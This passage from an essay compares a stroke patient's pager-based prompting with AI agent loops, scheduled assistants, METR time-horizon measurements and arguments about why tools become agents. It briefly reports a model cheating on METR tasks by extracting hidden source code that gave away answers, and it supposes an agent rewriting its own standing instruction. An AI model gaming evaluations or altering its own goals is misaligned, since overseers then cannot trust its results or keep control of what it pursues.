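Evans, Emslie and Wilson (1998), in *External cueing systems in the rehabilitation of executive impairments of action*, tried this with R.P., a 50-year-old woman who had had a stroke seven years earlier. Her memory and general intellect were intact. She knew she should take her medicine, water the plants, wash the clothes and turn up for her voluntary work, but she often didn't. The researchers gave her a pager that received a message when each task was due. They also gave her a paper checklist for her bath, because she washed in a fixed order, lost her place and began again. They measured her behaviour without the aids, with them, without them again and with them again, so that the passing of time alone could not explain an improvement. The aids got her to do things when she had meant to do them.

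R.P. had frontal lobe damage but did not have auto-activation deficit. She did many things unprompted, though often not what she had intended. She is closer to people with adynamia, who have plans but can't get started on them. Because she already had goals, her case is a good test of how much a bare reminder can do.

A randomised trial then tested the pager on 143 people, most of whom had had a head injury or stroke. Some received it after two weeks of observation and the others seven weeks later. Of those who completed the trial, more than 80 per cent managed everyday tasks significantly better with the pager than before they had it. Most of these were still doing better seven weeks after giving it back.

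So for many people the prompts had built a habit that no longer needed them. But *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2007) found that this was not true of everyone. It compared the head-injury patients with 36 people who had had strokes. The pager helped both groups, but the stroke patients returned to their starting level once it was taken away. They were older and more recently injured, and they scored worse on tests of planning and self-control. Head-injury patients with worse scores on these tests also kept less of the benefit.

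R.P. herself used the pager for about five years. Then she and her husband replaced it with an electronic organiser that she could program herself, hoping to make her more independent. It helped for a while, but she used it less and less and finally stopped. Ten years after the original study, Fish and colleagues found that her test scores had hardly changed, and the couple estimated that she took five hours to get ready in the morning.

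Fish and colleagues reintroduced the checklist and the pager separately. R.P. received 14 pager messages a day on a schedule she and her husband had drawn up. Compared with no aid, the pager shortened her morning routine by about an hour and her evening routine by 37 minutes, and she took all her medication without her husband reminding her. The checklist made no difference to the mornings and helped only a little otherwise, although she filled it in diligently. When the researchers took the pager away for a week, her performance immediately returned to its old level.

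Her husband, who also recorded the timings, thought the pager worked because its messages seemed to come from somebody else. That would explain why the organiser failed, since its reminders were her own. It also fits the man at the lawn mower, whose son's voice got him moving. But the pager may also have worked because it bleeped and interrupted whatever she was doing, which a sheet of paper can't do.

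The reminders restored R.P.'s actions but not her ability to prompt herself, and one reminder was not always enough. In one test, she had to start five simple jobs within 15 minutes. She could explain the aim before and afterwards, but she attempted only two of the jobs, even though the tester reminded her halfway through.

Reminders also tend to help only with what they mention. In *Google Calendar*, Baldwin and Powell (2014) sent phone alerts to a 43-year-old man with severe memory problems after a head injury. He forgot less in the three activities that the alerts covered, but his forgetting did not change in two of the three activities they left out. Somebody would have had to decide what the retired police officer should want before the pager company could send him anything useful.

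### A timer, an instruction and a loop

It is much easier to do the same for a language model. Suppose a village hall committee wants help with bookings. A volunteer writes a short program that runs at seven every morning and sends a model this standing instruction: "Answer new booking requests. Check the calendar first. Save replies as drafts for the secretary. Finish when no requests are left." It also sends a list of actions the program can carry out, such as fetching emails. One morning might go as follows.

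| Call | What the program adds to the input | What the model outputs | What the program then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instruction and the list of actions | A request for new emails | Fetches them |
| 2 | An email asking for the hall at 2 p.m. on 14 March | A request for that day's calendar | Looks it up |
| 3 | A children's party has the hall until 3 p.m. | A reply offering 3.30 p.m. | Saves it as a draft |
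| 4 | Confirmation that the draft is saved | A request for new emails | Finds none |
| 5 | A note that there are no new emails | A statement that the work is finished | Stops until seven the next morning |

As in an ordinary chat, the program sends the whole record again with each call. If the instruction and the list take up 400 tokens and each call adds 200, the inputs for the five calls total 400 + 600 + 800 + 1,000 + 1,200 = 4,000 tokens. For a job with thousands of calls, the program has to summarise or drop old material.

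The program stops when an output contains no further request. A sensible volunteer would also set a limit, such as 20 calls, because a model can get stuck. Without a limit, a model like the one that repeated the same actions for 50 turns could run up a bill all night.

Each kind of help the nurse gave her patient with the potatoes has a counterpart here. The timer gives the signal to start, the email supplies the topic, the instruction states the goal and what counts as finished, and the loop gives a new prompt after every step. R.P.'s pager gave the signal to start and a little of the repeated prompting.

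By the definition used here, the booking system is a self-directed agent in a modest way. The model alone isn't, since it does nothing until the program calls it. But the system also includes the timer and the instruction, and as a whole it keeps a goal that nobody has given it that day and acts on it without anyone's help. One could say the same of R.P. and her pager together.

The volunteer could also let the model set the timer, so that it runs again at noon if it predicts an answer by then. This would be like R.P.'s use of her organiser. If the volunteer also let the model rewrite the standing instruction, the committee would no longer be the only one able to change the goal, and the system could drift far from bookings without anyone having decided that it should.

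### Assistants that start by themselves

Companies now sell this sort of arrangement to the public. In January 2025, OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT, so that a user could ask for something such as a news summary every morning. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI announced that September, does not need a request for each topic. It does research overnight, drawing on the user's past chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar, and presents the results as cards the next day.

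To the user, Pulse seems to act unprompted, but a schedule prompts the model and OpenAI instructs it to look for things the user would find helpful. The model chooses only the topic, from subjects the user has already shown an interest in. The overnight session described in *GenericAgent* worked in much the same way, with the user's absence as the trigger.

According to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to go beyond morning summaries and get things done on users' behalf. It faces competition from Meta, which launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. On OpenAI's new test of errands such as shopping and planning meals, GPT-6 Astra scored 80 per cent, against 49.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. OpenAI ran the test on its own models, using tasks written by users. The results show that the assistant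 has become better at errands when asked, but the test does not measure how well it would choose errands for itself.

### How long can they keep going?

The usual measure of how much work an AI agent can do from one instruction is METR's time horizon. METR times people on a large set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model in an agent loop. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model's own running time can be very different, since it may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes or fail after two days.

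The horizon has grown quickly. Faisal (2026) summarizes METR's November 2026 update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. He writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He takes these figures from another news outlet, The Information. The older estimate was a doubling every four months, which gives an eightfold increase in a year, compared with about tenfold at the newer rate.

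METR's title for the update is more guarded. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as evidence about the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Cheating is one reason these abilities are hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that its figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, since counting a cheat as a success gives a longer horizon than counting it as a failure. METR had detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent loop. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

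The choice of tasks matters as well, because a test needs tasks that somebody can mark, and those are the easiest for companies to train models on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update therefore added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models marked philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

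AI may also perform worse on real work than on tests. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI show much shorter horizons than METR's chart does. He uses a stricter standard, the length of task that AI completes successfully 80 per cent of the time. At OpenAI, this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have if it had followed METR's trend. Four months is a short period, and staff may give a better model harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, employers care more about how AI performs on their own work than on METR's tasks.

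None of these measurements concerns initiation, because someone gave the model every task. They show that a model can now do a great deal from a single prompt. The failed test designs are more relevant to what happens when nobody assigns a task, because designing a useful test means working out what is worth finding out. Several patients had a similar weakness in the card-sorting tests.

The models of late 2026 are very easy to start, but they still need help choosing what to do. R.P. had nearly the reverse problem. She knew what was worth doing that morning and only needed help starting.

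### Why tools turn into agents

If a loop is this easy to add, companies will add it wherever it is profitable. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, that it nearly always will be. A tool in his sense gives advice and leaves a person to act on it. He expects agents to beat tools by being both more useful and more intelligent.

His argument about usefulness starts with the time people take. Suppose an insurer's software spends 90 minutes on a claim and a clerk spends 10 minutes approving it. The clerk accounts for a tenth of the total, and removing him would save little. Now the software becomes ten times faster and takes 9 minutes. The claim takes 19 minutes and the clerk accounts for more than half of it. In general, if people do a share *h* of the original work and software does the rest *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

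1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

With *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 10, the overall speedup is about 5.3, and it can never exceed 1/*h* = 10, however good the software gets. So each improvement in the software increases the clerk's share of the total time. Having to wait for a person to prompt the software causes the same kind of delay as having to wait for a person to approve its results. If the hall's secretary had to ask each morning whether there were any bookings, no replies would go out until she was up.

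Gwern adds that people who check a machine's work lose the skill to do it well. In a form of chess where players could consult a computer, the humans contributed a lot at first. By around 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

He also argues that acting makes a system cleverer. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the results are clear needs fewer patients than one with a fixed number, and a system that chooses which examples to study learns more from each. He offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, provided they have had enough experience to learn when to hold back. An agent can choose only to answer, so it can match any tool, and it does better whenever acting helps.

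The proof depends heavily on the condition that an agent holds back when it should, and OpenAI's agents in July did not do so. The proof also compares only performance, so a customer who cares about safety or cost could sensibly prefer the tool.

The argument about intelligence also supports less than the essay's title suggests. Many of the "actions" Gwern lists, such as giving more weight to some parts of the input than to others, take place inside a single computation. Every chat model does that, and none starts anything unprompted. A system can choose what to look at next while it works on somebody else's question, as the businessman presumably did at the card table. So the argument about intelligence gives developers a reason to build systems that act during a task, but only the argument about usefulness gives them a reason to let systems start tasks.

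In his 2019 Slate Star Codex review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Scott Alexander weighed Gwern's side against Drexler's plan for many separate services. He reported that Drexler worried more about people misusing such services than about the services going wrong by themselves, and he found the general picture plausible. But he suspected that services would be less effective than agents, so there would eventually be pressure to build agents, and he could not see why Drexler disagreed. He also wondered whether a system that can't decide for itself what to read or whom to consult would at some point fall behind one that can.

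One reason to accept Drexler's picture has weakened since 2019. Separate programs then translated languages and played Go, and Alexander saw no reason why anyone would build a single system to do both. Now a single chat model can translate, write software and plan holidays. A general system like this is easier to turn into an agent than a translation app is, because it can already do most of what an agent would need to do.

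The companies have behaved roughly as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. It also says that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven whether or not anyone wants that. This is the disputed claim about long tasks again, but the commercial point doesn't depend on it.

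Gwern allowed that regulation and the fear of disasters might slow the change. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that safety concerns had made OpenAI abandon its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But this delayed only one product, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which is also an agent.

### Who chooses the work?

The best evidence against a simple reading of Gwern comes from the companies that would gain most from removing people. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI wrote that people "still set our research priorities".

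Anthropic published its own measure that month, estimating that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, so leading a project does not mean deciding that it should exist. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, which could bias them. Even if the true figure is half as large, the change within six months is striking.

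METR has since studied Anthropic from the inside, and the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises its report (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of what might limit further progress.

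By the formula for the insurer, a twofold speed-up is possible even if people still do half of the original work, provided the AI's half takes almost no time. So the finding fits both a company where people choose every project and one where they don't. But for a speed-up of five or ten times, people would have to do less than half the work, and the time they spend choosing projects would limit the speed-up as the clerk's ten minutes does at the insurer.

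The failed test designs give the companies a reason to keep people choosing the projects for now, since a bad choice wastes all the work that follows. That reason would disappear if models became good at choosing.

### A property or a setting?

R.P.'s difficulty in starting did not change in ten years, and the pager compensated for it only while she wore it. KD's difficulty was less fixed, but it took a drug acting on his brain to change it.

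A bare model's failure to start is just as stable, because a network never runs until a program calls it. But nobody has to change the network to get round this. The same model can answer the hall's emails at seven each morning or sit idle in a chat window, depending on a few lines of code. Whoever deploys the system therefore helps decide whether it waits to be asked, and that isn't always the developer. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can limit how many steps an agent takes, but would find it hard to tell a message that a customer typed from one that the customer's timer sent. If people can download the model, the developer has no say in whether it waits.

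This also matters for the oracle designs, because keeping the promise that a system will only answer questions depends partly on how people use it, including anyone who gains access later.

However, what a model does when a timer wakes it with a vague instruction depends on its training. When Kozachek and Srivastava left models with a folder of unfinished work, most read it and changed nothing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually continued the work. A developer can make a model more inclined to ask before acting, and the model keeps that inclination when it is used in different software. The inclination isn't very stable, though, since the OpenLife agents became more active after changes that included new instructions. The software around a model can also change how much it achieves. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of unfamiliar puzzles with a neutral program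 around it and 99.9 per cent with a specialised one.

An outside prompt can also stop while it is still needed or continue after it no longer is. When R.P. stopped setting her organiser, the reminders stopped, and she stopped doing the things they had prompted. The hall's program will keep prompting the model at seven every morning until somebody cancels it, even if the committee has sold the hall.
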